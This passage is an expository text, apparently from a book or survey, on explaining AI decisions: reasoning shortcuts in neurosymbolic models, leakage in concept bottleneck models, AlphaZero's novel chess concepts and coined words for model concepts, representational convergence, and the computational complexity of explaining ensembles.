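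The number of shortcuts is certain to be zero if the data covers every combination and each combination has its own decision, but the second condition is hard to meet for a car that can only stop or go. Another way to rule out shortcuts is to have the same network read each object separately and to use a rule that gives a different answer for each pair of identical objects. Addition is such a rule, because 0 + 0, 1 + 1 and so on up to 9 + 9 all have different sums, so the full digit-addition task has no shortcuts for a network that reads each digit separately. The guarantee is weaker for a network that is nearly perfect. The limit on its digit-reading errors shrinks with the square root of its errors in the sums, so cutting the errors in the sums a hundredfold lowers that limit only about tenfold.

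Finding out whether a larger rule set allows a shortcut can be very hard. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino prove in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) that the question is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large case. Counting the shortcuts is even harder. Checking that no two concepts can be swapped isn't enough, because the rules may still allow three or more to be swapped in a cycle.

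People can miscount what even four short rules allow, as a small example from Takemura and colleagues shows. Four images show the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3, once each. The first and last must add up to 3, and so must the middle two. Eight remappings of images to digits satisfy these rules. Takemura and colleagues say that fixing the second image as a 1 reduces these to four, but it leaves two, because the third image must then be the 2 and the other two images can only be 0 and 3, in either order. Four would be right if two images could share a digit.

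### Measured accuracy of concepts and decisions

On some benchmarks, researchers know the true concepts, so they can check a system's concepts separately from its decisions. Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026) did this on three tasks in *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*. They compared an existing method that learns from decisions alone with their own, which also gets one labelled picture of each concept. All figures are averages over ten training runs.

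| Task | Labelled pictures per concept | Concepts right | Decisions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this 4 × 4 Sudoku board valid? | 0 | 32% | 76% |
| Is this 4 × 4 Sudoku board valid? | 1 | 99% | 90% |
| What is the sum of these two digits? | 0 | 27% | 5% |
| What is the sum of these two digits? | 1 | 96% | 93% |
| Which pattern do these shapes follow? | 1 | 90% | 82% |

The Sudoku network without labels judged about three quarters of the boards correctly but read only 32% of the digits correctly. Guessing would get 25% of the digits right, since the boards contain only the digits 1 to 4. The network can misread digits and still judge a board correctly because a valid board stays valid if, for example, we swap all the 1s and 2s. There are 24 ways to rename four digits, and a random renaming leaves one digit in four with its own name on average, which is not far from the network's 32%. The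 network's decisions were far from perfect, so this is not a shortcut in the strict sense, but it shows how little we can learn about the network's concepts from its decisions.

The decisions were bad in the sums task too, because the network was trained on pairs in which both digits were odd or both were even, but tested on mixed pairs. These new combinations of familiar digits caused the same problem as the new rule did in the ambulance example.

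It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the labelled pictures. When Galván-López and colleagues removed them from their Sudoku method, it still read 90% of the digits correctly, but its accuracy on whole boards fell to 60%. A board has 16 digits, so if errors were independent, 90% accuracy per digit would get all 16 right less than a fifth of the time. When they kept the labelled pictures but limited the method to one candidate solution per board, digit accuracy fell to 73%. So the labelled pictures don't seem to be enough without a good search for solutions.

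### Concept bottleneck models

Concept bottleneck models have the same two steps, but they learn the second step as well. A network reports named concepts, such as a bird's wing color, and a simple formula, usually a weighted sum, turns them into a decision. Their training data normally includes labels for the concepts, which ought to prevent shortcuts. Training often makes a single sum as small as possible:

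error in the decisions + λ × error in the concepts

If λ is small, training rewards the network more for helping the decision than for reporting the concepts correctly. The network can pass extra information to the formula because it reports each concept as a number between 0 and 1. Values of 0.6 and 0.9 for "red" could both count as yes, while the difference between them gives the formula information about the object's shape. Researchers call this leakage.

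*Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, 2026) measures leakage by training several models separately, then combining one model's concept detector with another's formula. If "red" means red in both models, the new pair should work as well as the original pairs. The experiment used artificial pictures, each showing a single shape, with ten concepts for its shape, color, size and position, and five possible decisions.

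| λ | Decisions right | Concepts right | Decisions right after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 98.5% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 56.6% | 26.1% |
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 51.6% | 20.5% |

With weak supervision, the models still made almost perfect decisions, but each model's concepts were useless with any formula except its own. After the swap, the decisions were about as good as guessing. The 51.6% accuracy is lower than the 60% a detector would get by answering "no" to everything, because exactly four of the ten concepts are true of each picture.

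The results were much better on photographs of 200 bird species with 112 labelled attributes and λ set to 1. The detectors agreed with the labels 95.7% of the time, and swapping lowered accuracy by only half a percentage point. This is good evidence that concept labels can work on real images if the training gives them enough weight. The model still failed on individual birds. For a photograph of a groove-billed ani, five detectors put the probability of "grey legs" at 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99, and the model called the bird a shiny cowbird.

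High agreement with the labels also doesn't show what a detector responds to. If wings always appear against a blue sky in the photographs, a detector for "wings" can agree with every label by detecting the sky. The main criticism of concept bottleneck models in *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues, 2026) is that a user can see that "has stripes" is on but can't check what in the image turned it on.

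When the formula is also learned, the concepts and the rule can both be wrong in ways that cancel out. Marconato and colleagues note that this allows far more shortcuts than fixed rules do. Some are harmless, such as when two concepts' names are swapped and their weights in the formula are swapped to match. But even correct concept labels may not be enough, since a model can learn the right concepts and still combine them by the wrong rule.

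### Remedies and their costs

Labelling the concepts is the obvious remedy, but in the worst case every combination of concepts needs labels. A flexible network can fit the labelled combinations and still get the rest wrong, and the number of combinations doubles with each added yes-or-no concept. The network needs fewer labels if it processes each object separately, but then another program has to find the objects. Models trained on pictures and text from the internet can supply the labels cheaply, but Marra and colleagues warn that a system may then inherit those models' errors about the concepts.

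Changing the rules requires no labels. For the car, engineers could add a rule that the light is never red and green at once. A network that reports pedestrians as red lights would then break this rule whenever somebody stepped into the road at a green light. This works only if the training data contains such images and the camera never sees two sets of lights at once. In other cases the rules are fixed. For example, engineers can't add a rule to arithmetic to make the digits easier to identify.

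Another option is to train the network on several tasks that share the same concepts. Here are the counts for the two digit pairs from before if the network also has to predict whether the first digit is larger, or predict the product.

| What the network must get right | Remappings that fit |
|---|---|
| Sum | 60 |
| Sum, and whether the first digit is larger | 15 |
| Sum and product | 4 |
| All three | 1 |

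The sum and product together don't quite rule out every incorrect remapping, though Marconato and colleagues say they do. The numbers 4 and 5 have the same sum and product in either order, and so do 3 and 2. Adding the comparison settles the order, so the three tasks together leave only the correct remapping. Each extra task needs its own labels, and it's hard to know in advance which tasks will be enough. Researchers have no general method for constructing such tasks.

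Prototypes reduce the amount of labelling needed. The network gets one or a few labelled pictures of each concept and classifies new images by their similarity to these. If the pictures of each concept form a separate cluster, this removes as many shortcuts as labelling every image. Handwritten digits meet this condition better than pedestrians, whose appearance varies more.

Colamonaco and colleagues use prototypes to let people check the concepts as well. Their model cuts an image into parts and matches each part to one of several learned example pictures. "Red" then means "looks like one of these pictures", and a person can look through the pictures, correct the concepts assigned to them, and delete bad ones. They report accuracy similar to that of other concept bottleneck models, but their method needs concept labels and a program that cuts up the images. The pictures can also be ambiguous,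 for example if everything red in them is also round.

Some remedies need no extra labels but remove only certain shortcuts. If the network has to redraw the image from its concepts, it can't give two different digits the same label, but it can still label each as the other. For concept bottleneck models, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez trained one detector with five formulas at once and hid a random fifth of the concepts from each formula, so that the detector couldn't adapt to just one. With λ at 0.1, accuracy after swapping rose from 26% to 49%, but the share of correct concepts rose only from 57% to 62%.

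Another approach is to accept that some shortcuts will remain and have the system flag the concepts they affect. Most predictors assign high confidence to their wrong concepts. A method called bears trains a group of networks, usually five to ten, to reach the same decisions through different concepts. One network may label pedestrians as red lights while another does the opposite, but all of them will label green lights the same way if the rules and data leave only one way to do so. Averaging their outputs gives low confidence for pedestrians and red lights and high confidence for green lights. People then know which explanations to distrust and which concepts are most worth labelling. Agreement between the networks is weaker evidence than disagreement, because they may all have learned the same shortcut.

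A single network often can't represent this kind of uncertainty. In the XOR task with one shortcut left, it should assign an image of 10 a probability of one half of being 10 and one half of being 01. Most predictors give each bit a separate probability, so at best they can assign one half to each bit. But that also gives 00 and 11 a quarter each, which lowers the probability that the bits differ to one half. These predictors therefore can't represent the uncertainty about the concepts while remaining confident in the correct decision. A newer method, NeSyDM, avoids this with a single network that fills in the concepts one after another, so that each can depend on the others.

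It is not clear how well any of this works outside the laboratory. Marconato and colleagues list ten ways to reduce shortcuts. Researchers have tried four of them, including concept labels and prototypes, on real dashcam images, and none removed every shortcut.

### Do shortcuts matter if the decisions are right?

These are small networks learning from scratch, while a real car would plausibly use a network that could already tell people from traffic lights. Marconato and colleagues expect training on huge numbers of captioned pictures to partly replace concept labels, because a model has to separate basic colors and shapes to match pictures to captions. They also cite findings that such models still get some basic visual concepts wrong. Nobody knows how common shortcuts are in real applications, and researchers chose many of the benchmarks because they allow shortcuts. The experiments are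 therefore poor evidence of how often deployed systems learn shortcuts, but they do show that a system with a good record of decisions may still have learned one.

A more basic objection, which Marconato and colleagues accept, is that a shortcut does no harm if people only want the right decisions. By definition, a shortcut leaves the decisions on the training data unchanged, and the rules still apply to whatever the network outputs. A Sudoku checker that swaps 1s and 2s, for example, still checks grids correctly. Even someone who wants an explanation may not mind some mistakes, such as confusing one kind of obstacle in the road with another.

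The objection seems right, but it applies to fewer cases than one might think. People often choose a neuro-symbolic predictor over an ordinary network because they want to read its concepts or reuse them elsewhere, and shortcuts undermine both. It is also hard to know in advance whether only the present decisions will matter. The sums network failed when given familiar digits in new pairs, even though the task and rules had not changed.

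Some shortcuts are easy to repair after training. If a network has only swapped the names of its concepts, as in the flipped XOR, someone can use a few labelled images to find the swap and correct the names. Renaming can't repair the car's "red light" symbol, because it merges two concepts. The most accurate short name would be "reason to stop". The explanation would then be true, but it wouldn't tell the passenger which of the two concepts made the car stop.

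## Concepts for which people have no word

The car's "red light" symbol merged two concepts, but "reason to stop" was at least an accurate name for it. A system could also have a concept that helps it decide well in many situations but that no existing word describes. Any label from our present vocabulary would then be wrong.

The usual example comes from 2016, when the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game surprised Lee and the commentators. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, suggest that AlphaGo recognised a general pattern that no person had thought of, and say that nobody has yet identified it. One surprising move is weak evidence of a new concept, though, because a program can also find such a move by calculating further ahead than people do. Finding the concept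 inside the program and teaching it to somebody would be stronger evidence.

### New chess concepts in AlphaZero

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to do this with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. It has a neural network that judges positions and suggests moves, and a search that explores a tree of possible moves and replies.

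They assumed that a concept is a direction in the network's inner state, as researchers do when they extract features from language models. To find candidates, they used the search tree, which contains the line of play that AlphaZero preferred as well as worse lines that it considered. If AlphaZero preferred a line because of some concept, that concept should be more active along it than along the others. For each candidate, the researchers therefore looked for a direction v, with as few non-zero numbers as possible, that satisfies

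v · (state at step t of the preferred line) > v · (state at step t of a worse line), for every t

The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results. Suppose each state has only two numbers. The preferred line goes from (3, 1) to (4, 2), and the worse line goes from (1, 2) to (2, 3). The direction (1, 0) passes because 3 is more than 1 and 4 is more than 2, but (0, 1) fails at the first step because 1 is less than 2. A real candidate had to pass against several worse lines that branched off at different points. For plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality.

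This procedure has no predefined target, so it also finds ideas that every strong player knows and directions that fit only a single position. Schut and colleagues used two filters to remove these.

The first was for teachability. They collected positions that satisfied a concept's inequalities and selected an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than a fifth of those positions. They trained this weaker version on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. If the concept was useful, the weaker version improved much more than it did after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.

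The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers tried to reconstruct each direction from a set of directions typical of AlphaZero's games, and then from a set of the same size typical of grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the better reconstruction at every set size. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, so fewer than 2 in 100 of the original candidates passed both filters.

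The student was another version of AlphaZero, so a concept could pass the teachability filter even if no person could learn it. A concept could also pass the novelty filter if grandmasters know it but rarely reach positions where it applies.

### What the grandmasters learned

Schut and colleagues then recruited four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, and assigned each a different set of three or four concepts. The grandmasters first solved about four puzzles per concept. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

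| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

(The paper gives the fourth gain as 6 points, which would be right for 7 of 16.) Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

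In one puzzle, the grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero instead puts the bishop on g5 first, Black attacks it by moving a pawn to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3. The only difference is the pawn on h6, which weakens Black's king so much that White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and come out better. Without the pawn move, White would be losing. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before seeing the solutions and two of four afterwards.

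The evidence is weaker than the paper's statistics suggest. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. But scores change by whole puzzles, and the 13 results add up to 11, with eight rises, two falls and three zeros. The standard error of such results is at least 0.3, so the gain is less than three standard errors above zero. If each of the ten scores that changed had been equally likely to rise or fall, eight or more would have risen about 5% of the time.

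The study also had no comparison group, so the solutions may have taught the grandmasters to look for strange moves in general rather than these particular concepts. Schut and colleagues mention this, but think that top players are less susceptible to it because they look for such moves all the time. They could have tested it by showing players the solutions for one concept and then giving them puzzles for another. They call the study a proof of concept, which seems right. It suggests that very strong players can learn something from a few of AlphaZero's examples, but provides little evidence about how often this works and none about ordinary players.

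The study also didn't produce any words for the concepts. The researchers describe another of them as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", and warn that such labels oversimplify. They admit that it is not immediately clear what two puzzles for the same concept have in common. The bishop move described above is easy to explain in ordinary chess terms, but we have no name for whatever leads AlphaZero to look for such moves in positions that seem quite different to us. So a decision can have a good explanation in existing words even if the concept behind it has no word. That explanation gives a reason why the move is good, but it may leave out part of what made AlphaZero choose it.

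### Coining new words

If a concept has no name, we could give it one. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that a long description might do instead, but point out that this would be awkward. Without the word "house", we would have to describe a house each time we mentioned one, and we couldn't form "houseboat" or "courthouse". A new word also discourages us from assuming that we already know what it means. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI found a "sentiment neuron" that was fairly good at telling positive from negative text. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would call its concept "sentiment" with a small M for "machine", as a reminder that it probably differs from ours.

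Researchers can also teach a language model a new word by adding it to the model's vocabulary and training only the numbers that represent it, using examples of answers with and without some property. In one test, they had Google's Gemma score its own answers, then trained a word on the difference between the answers it scored highest and lowest. When they asked for an answer that was "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma wrote effusively. When they asked for the opposite, it refused to help with a tiramisu recipe. Gemma gave the first kind of answer an average score of 3.8 out of 5 and the second kind 3.2. The difference is small, partly because Gemma gives nearly everything a 4, but it is some evidence of what Gemma rates highly.

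Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the method on seven properties, including flattery, brevity and wrong answers. On average, the new words closed 92% of the gap between a small Gemma model's normal answers and the training examples. The researchers also questioned the model about each word, had a second model summarise its replies, and put the summary in the request in place of the word. The summaries closed 83% of the gap on average, compared with 39% for the best one-word synonyms.

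Some of these synonyms would mislead a person. For a word that meant "in a single sentence", the model suggested "lack". The phrase "a lack answer" makes no sense in English, but asking Gemma for one cut its average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median for another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. Their test measures whether a description works on a model, so a description can pass even if no person would understand it.

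All seven properties already have ordinary names, which makes them poor examples of alien concepts. The researchers came closest with a word for answers to which a stronger model would assign a higher probability than to a reference answer. With this word, 67% of the small model's answers had the property, compared with 28% when the request contained five examples. We can define that property, but most of us couldn't recognise it in a text. Neither paper tested whether people could learn a coined word, so the grandmasters are better evidence about people, even though they learned from examples. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites similar evidence from Go, crediting AlphaGo's unconventional play with improving human players.

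### Explaining in words people already have

Kambhampati and colleagues propose that a system reason with its own concepts but keep a separate vocabulary of human concepts for explaining itself and taking advice. People supply the vocabulary, and the system learns to recognise when each term applies.

Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Gap*, built a working version for simple video games. For each concept, such as "skull on the left", they collected game states where it was true and others where it was false, and trained a classifier to tell them apart. A user can then ask why the system didn't follow some other plan. If that plan fails because an action is impossible, the system looks for a missing condition by elimination.

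Suppose that moving left fails, and that three of the user's concepts are false at that moment: "holding the key", "on a ladder" and "no skull on the left". The system tries moving left in other, similar states. The move works in one where the character has no key and in one where the character is not on a ladder, so neither is necessary. Only "no skull on the left" is true every time the move works, so the system explains that the move failed because there was a skull on the left. When the other plan is possible but has a higher cost, the system looks for concepts that explain the cost. For example, it may report that attacking with a skull on the left costs at least 500. It also calculates how probable its explanation is, because the classifiers make mistakes.

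People found these explanations useful. In one study, people preferred an explanation that named the missing condition to one that only pointed out the failed action in 19 of 20 choices. In another, students played a puzzle game in which they had to turn on a switch before pushing a box. The 23 who were told about the switch in words took 44 seconds on average, while 25 who saw a picture with the important regions highlighted, including the switch, took 134 seconds.

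If the vocabulary lacks the necessary term, the elimination should leave nothing on the list. If the vocabulary in the example lacked "no skull on the left", the system would reject the other two concepts and report that its vocabulary is incomplete. It could then ask the user for more concepts, perhaps highlighting part of the screen to show where the difficulty is. *Towards customizable reinforcement learning agents* (Soni, Thakur and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that learns a missing concept from less user feedback by using the concept's causal links to those it already knows.

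This warning won't always appear. Suppose the skull is always in a dark corridor, and the user has supplied the concept "the corridor is lit". If moving left works in every lit corridor the system tries and never in the dark one, the system won't eliminate this concept. It will cite the darkness as the reason moving left fails, and a user who has no word for the skull has no reason to doubt it. The system could find the mistake by trying a dark corridor without a skull, if one exists. In the games that Sreedharan and colleagues tested, the list contained the right concept, so the results don't show how often the warning would fail to appear.

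A more basic limit is that the user may not have the missing concept either. For systems that are better than people at a task, Kambhampati and colleagues suggest teaching people the concept with methods from tutoring software. Their proposal then becomes the same as the first one, and needs something like the grandmasters' puzzles.

Having the right vocabulary doesn't guarantee a good explanation either. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) tested eight language models on explaining why a chess engine rates one move above another, and checked whether the ideas in their explanations carried over to unseen continuations. Although the models' vocabulary includes many chess terms, their explanations often relied on surface observations that didn't carry over. The paper's alternative method first discovers reusable patterns, then uses them to explain moves in ordinary language.

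### Do capable systems end up with the same concepts?

This effort may be unnecessary if capable systems come to share our concepts anyway. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) argues that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. It reports that as vision models and language models get larger, their representations become more alike in which things they place close together and which they place far apart.

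John Wentworth, who made the argument about unlabelled diagrams, has defended a related idea, the natural abstraction hypothesis. On this view, the structure of the world itself makes some summaries more useful than others. For example, we can predict nearly all of a gas's effects on distant objects from its temperature and pressure, but almost none from the positions of single molecules. Very different minds should therefore learn many of the same concepts, including human ones.

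Chess provides some support for the idea that AI systems use concepts for which people have no word. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2022) accurately predicted the values of many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's inner states, although it had never seen a human game. But in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level and found that human concepts such as control of the center faded in its deeper layers. They could read these concepts with up to 85% accuracy from the early layers, but only 50–65% from the deeper ones.

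The deeper layers may contain alien concepts, or they may have discarded information that the network no longer needed to choose its move. An unfamiliar concept is also not necessarily a better one. Lomasov and colleagues note that the network's rating falls from 2750 to nearer amateur level in Chess960, a version of the game that shuffles the pieces' starting positions. Some of what the network has learned may just be patterns that depend on the usual starting position.

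The evidence for convergence between models depends on how one measures convergence. Local measures take each item's nearest neighbours in two models and count how many they share. Global measures compare the whole arrangement of items. Suppose both models put cats next to dogs, cars next to buses and apples next to pears, but one puts the animals near the vehicles and the other puts them near the fruit. The models have the same nearest neighbours but different overall arrangements. Among a cat, a car and an apple, the odd one out would be the apple in the first model and the car in the second.

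In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger and colleagues suspected that larger models had higher similarity scores partly by chance. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and keep the best match. Two models with 12 layers each allow 144 comparisons, while two with 48 layers each allow 2,304, so the larger pair has more opportunities to get a high score by chance. Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by comparing the scores with those from shuffled data. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the growth in global similarity then largely disappeared, but the growth in local similarity remained.

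Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction itself can remove a global trend because of how it handles the best match over layers, so they consider global convergence an open question. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but says there is no consensus on what the models are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that some of the measured agreement may be spurious correlation, unless something also determines what the representations are about.

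Even if models agreed completely with each other, they might not agree with people. To compare models with people directly, researchers often present three objects and ask which is the odd one out. The largest collection of human answers, THINGS, has 4.7 million judgements by 12,340 people about 1,854 objects, according to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025). *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) collected 35,000 such judgements from each of 77 models, using a sample of the same objects.

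A score on this kind of test means little unless the reader knows how the researchers calculated it. Guessing is right a third of the time on odd-one-out questions, but half the time in *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025), which asks which of two words is closer to another word. That paper also compares models' answers with the majority answer from at least 17 people, while *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) compares them with individual people's answers. If 12 of 17 people choose the same answer, a model that also chooses it scores 100% by the first method and 71% by the second.

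These tests also can't find concepts that people have no word for, because they start from a list of things that people have named. A model's concepts could match ours for all 1,854 objects and still include some that we lack. The earlier results on words suggest that the match isn't complete even for things with names.

In reply to the convergence argument, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that the gap between people and machines may have narrowed while machines were catching up with us, but will probably widen as they overtake us. This doesn't quite follow, because a machine can beat us by calculating faster with the same concepts. Convergence doesn't rule out alien concepts, though. If all good chess programs discovered the idea behind AlphaZero's bishop move, they would have converged on a concept for which people have no word. Entropy is presumably as natural a summary of a physical system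 as temperature, but it had no name until 1865.

### How much agreement an explanation needs

The system and the hearer only have to apply an explanation's terms to the same things, as with the blind passenger and the red light. It doesn't matter whether the car's network treats pedestrians as more like cyclists or more like dogs.

No fixed percentage of agreement is enough, because it matters where the disagreements are. Suppose a car and its passenger agree in 990 of 1,000 cases about whether something is a pedestrian. People mostly ask about decisions that surprise them, and a disagreement about what is in the road is likely to cause a surprise. If the passenger asks about 20 decisions and these include all ten disagreements, the word "pedestrian" will mislead in half of the explanations. The agreement also has to be higher when an explanation uses more terms. With 95% agreement on each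 term and independent errors, all the terms apply as the hearer expects 86% of the time with three terms, but only 60% of the time with ten.

If the system and the hearer agree only about which cases are most alike, the system can still explain a decision by pointing to a similar case, much as the grandmasters' puzzles did. That agreement would not be enough for an explanation that depends on how different two cases are. Even with examples, agreement may remain low. The grandmasters chose AlphaZero's move in 24 of the last 51 puzzles, so anyone using their new understanding to predict its moves would have been wrong slightly more often than right.

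## Decisions that depend on many interacting models

Even if we knew exactly what every symbol in an AI system responds to and had the right name for it, an explanation of a decision could still fail. The reasons for the decision may combine in a way that a list of them doesn't capture.

Imagine a car with three small models that warn of a collision. One uses the camera, one uses the radar, and one predicts where other road users are heading. The car stops if at least two give a warning. This time all three do, the car stops, and a passenger asks why.

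Removing any one of the models would not have changed the decision. The car stopped only because of these models, but no single model was the reason, as with the pedestrian at the red light.

Now suppose the car stops only if an odd number of models fire, which computer scientists call a parity rule. This would be a bad rule for a car, but a hall light with three switches works this way. If all three models fire again, the car stops, but now removing any one of them would make it drive on.

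| Models that fire | "At least two" rule | Parity rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | stop | stop |
| 2 | stop | go |
| 1 | go | stop |
| 0 | go | go |

Under the "at least two" rule, a warning never makes the car less likely to stop. Under the parity rule, a warning from the camera makes the car stop if the other two models agree with each other and go if they disagree, so we can't say whether the camera's warning is a reason to stop until we know whether the other two models agree.

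Someone who didn't know the rule might have to switch off every possible group of models to find out which groups matter. Each model is either in a group or not, so n models form 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty groups. Three models form 7 groups, 10 form 1,023, and 20 form 1,048,575. At one test per second, testing every group would take 12 days for 20 models and 34 years for 30.

A decision can be easy to explain even when many different groups of models could have produced it. "At least two of the three models warned of a collision" is a complete and faithful explanation, and "at least 501 of the 1,001" would be just as easy to understand, because the models are interchangeable. But most of the possible rules for combining 20 yes-or-no models can't be described much more briefly than by a table with about a million entries. Real systems probably use simpler rules than these, but we can't assume that their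 rules are as simple as a vote.

### What an average over groups hides

Game theory offers a popular way to reduce all these groups to one number per model, called the Shapley value. Imagine switching on the models one at a time, in every possible order. Each time, we note how much the decision changes when a particular model joins, and then we average over the orders. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, give the standard formula, which comes to the same thing:

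value of model i = sum over all groups S without i of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here |S| is the number of models in group S, and v is the outcome when only that group fires, with 1 for stop and 0 for go. The factorial term is the fraction of orderings in which exactly the models in S come before model i.

Three models can join in six different orders. Under the "at least two" rule, the decision always changes when the second model joins. Each model comes second in two of the six orders, so each has a value of 1/3. Under the parity rule, the first model changes the decision to stop (+1), the second changes it back (−1) and the third changes it to stop again (+1). Each model takes each place equally often, so its value is (1 − 1 + 1) ÷ 3, which is also 1/3.

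The two rules therefore have the same Shapley values, although removing one model changes nothing under one rule and reverses the decision under the other. "Stop if any model fires" and "stop only if all three fire" also give each model a value of 1/3. Shapley values always add up to the total change in the outcome, so three interchangeable models each get an equal share whatever the rule.

An average can also hide a model's influence completely. With two models and the parity rule, the car goes when both fire. Each model has an effect of +1 when it joins first and −1 when it joins second, so each has an average effect of zero. Yet the car would have stopped if just one of them had not fired.

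Shapley values give each model a single score, which leaves out how the models interact. The usual argument for using them is that they are unique. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), they are the only additive scores with three sensible properties, one of which is that the scores account for the whole output. That is a good reason to use them if we want one number per model. Researchers can recover some of the information about interactions by calculating similar values for pairs and larger groups. For 20 models, this means calculating values for 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three.

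### How hard it is to find an explanation

Complexity theory studies how the time needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) use it to compare how easily a computer can explain the decisions of different kinds of model. They imagine a journal whose software has rejected a paper. The editor could tell the author the smallest change that would have got the paper accepted. Or the editor could give a sufficient reason, a few facts that guarantee rejection whatever else is in the paper, such as having more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 points. The editor could also say how often the software accepts papers with a certain property.

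These questions do distinguish the two rules for the car.

| Question | "At least two" rule | Parity rule |
|---|---|---|
| How many models would have to change to reverse the decision? | 2 | 1 |
| How many firing models are enough to guarantee it? | 2 | 3 |
| If the camera model fires, in how many of the four possible cases does the car stop? | 3 | 2 |
| What is each model's Shapley value? | 1/3 | 1/3 |

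Barceló and colleagues answered the questions for single decision trees, linear models and neural networks. A linear model adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold. Bassan and colleagues then studied ensembles, in which many models vote on a decision. In the next table, "easy" means that a computer can answer the question in polynomial time, so doubling the size of the problem multiplies the time by a limited factor. "Hard" means that no method can answer it in polynomial time in every case, unless a widely held assumption such as P ≠ NP is false.

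| Task | One tree | Trees voting | One linear model | Linear models voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check that certain features guarantee the decision | easy | hard | easy | hard |
| Find the smallest change that reverses it | easy | hard | easy | hard |
| Find the smallest sufficient reason | hard | harder still | easy | harder still |
| Count the cases with a given outcome | easy | hard | hard | hard |
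| Calculate Shapley values | easy | hard | hard | hard |

A single decision tree mostly deserves its reputation for being easy to explain, since nearly every explanation task is harder for a neural network. But when many trees vote on a decision, each of the four tasks that Barceló and colleagues studied falls in the same complexity class as it does for a neural network. By this measure, combining trees removes their entire advantage over the network, although each tree is as readable as before.

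Two linear models are enough to cause the problem. Suppose four features have the numbers 14, 23, 31 and 42. One model fires if the numbers of the features present add up to at least 65, another fires if they add up to at most 65, and the car stops only if both fire. Questions about either model alone are easy because we can start with the largest numbers. But both models fire only when the total is exactly 65, and determining whether any selection of numbers has a given total is a famously hard problem. With four numbers we soon find 23 + 42, but 40 numbers would allow over a trillion selections.

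An input ends up at one end point, or leaf, of each tree, so if there are only a few trees, a computer can go through every combination of leaves. Two trees with 1,000 leaves each have a million combinations, but the same 2,000 leaves divided equally among 200 trees have 10²⁰⁰. Bassan and colleagues therefore recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones.

TreeSHAP, a widely used program, calculates exact Shapley values for ensembles of trees in polynomial time, according to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*. This is consistent with these results because TreeSHAP uses a particular definition of v and typically explains a total score rather than the final decision. The Shapley values of a sum are the sums of the Shapley values, so a program can deal with each tree separately and add up the results. The trees interact in the final decision because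 it depends on whether their total passes a threshold.

Hardness here also refers to the worst case, and many practical cases may be manageable. Marra and colleagues point out that solvers can reason about problems with millions of variables, far more than any person could. Barceló and colleagues don't claim that their measure is the right definition of interpretability. It measures how much work it takes to find an explanation, not to read one. A computer might search for days to find that three features guarantee the decision of 500 trees. Anyone could understand that result, but they would have to take it on trust, because checking that those features are enough is also a hard problem. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) concludes that even models designed to be interpretable can take exponential time to explain.

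### Expert systems with hundreds or thousands of rules

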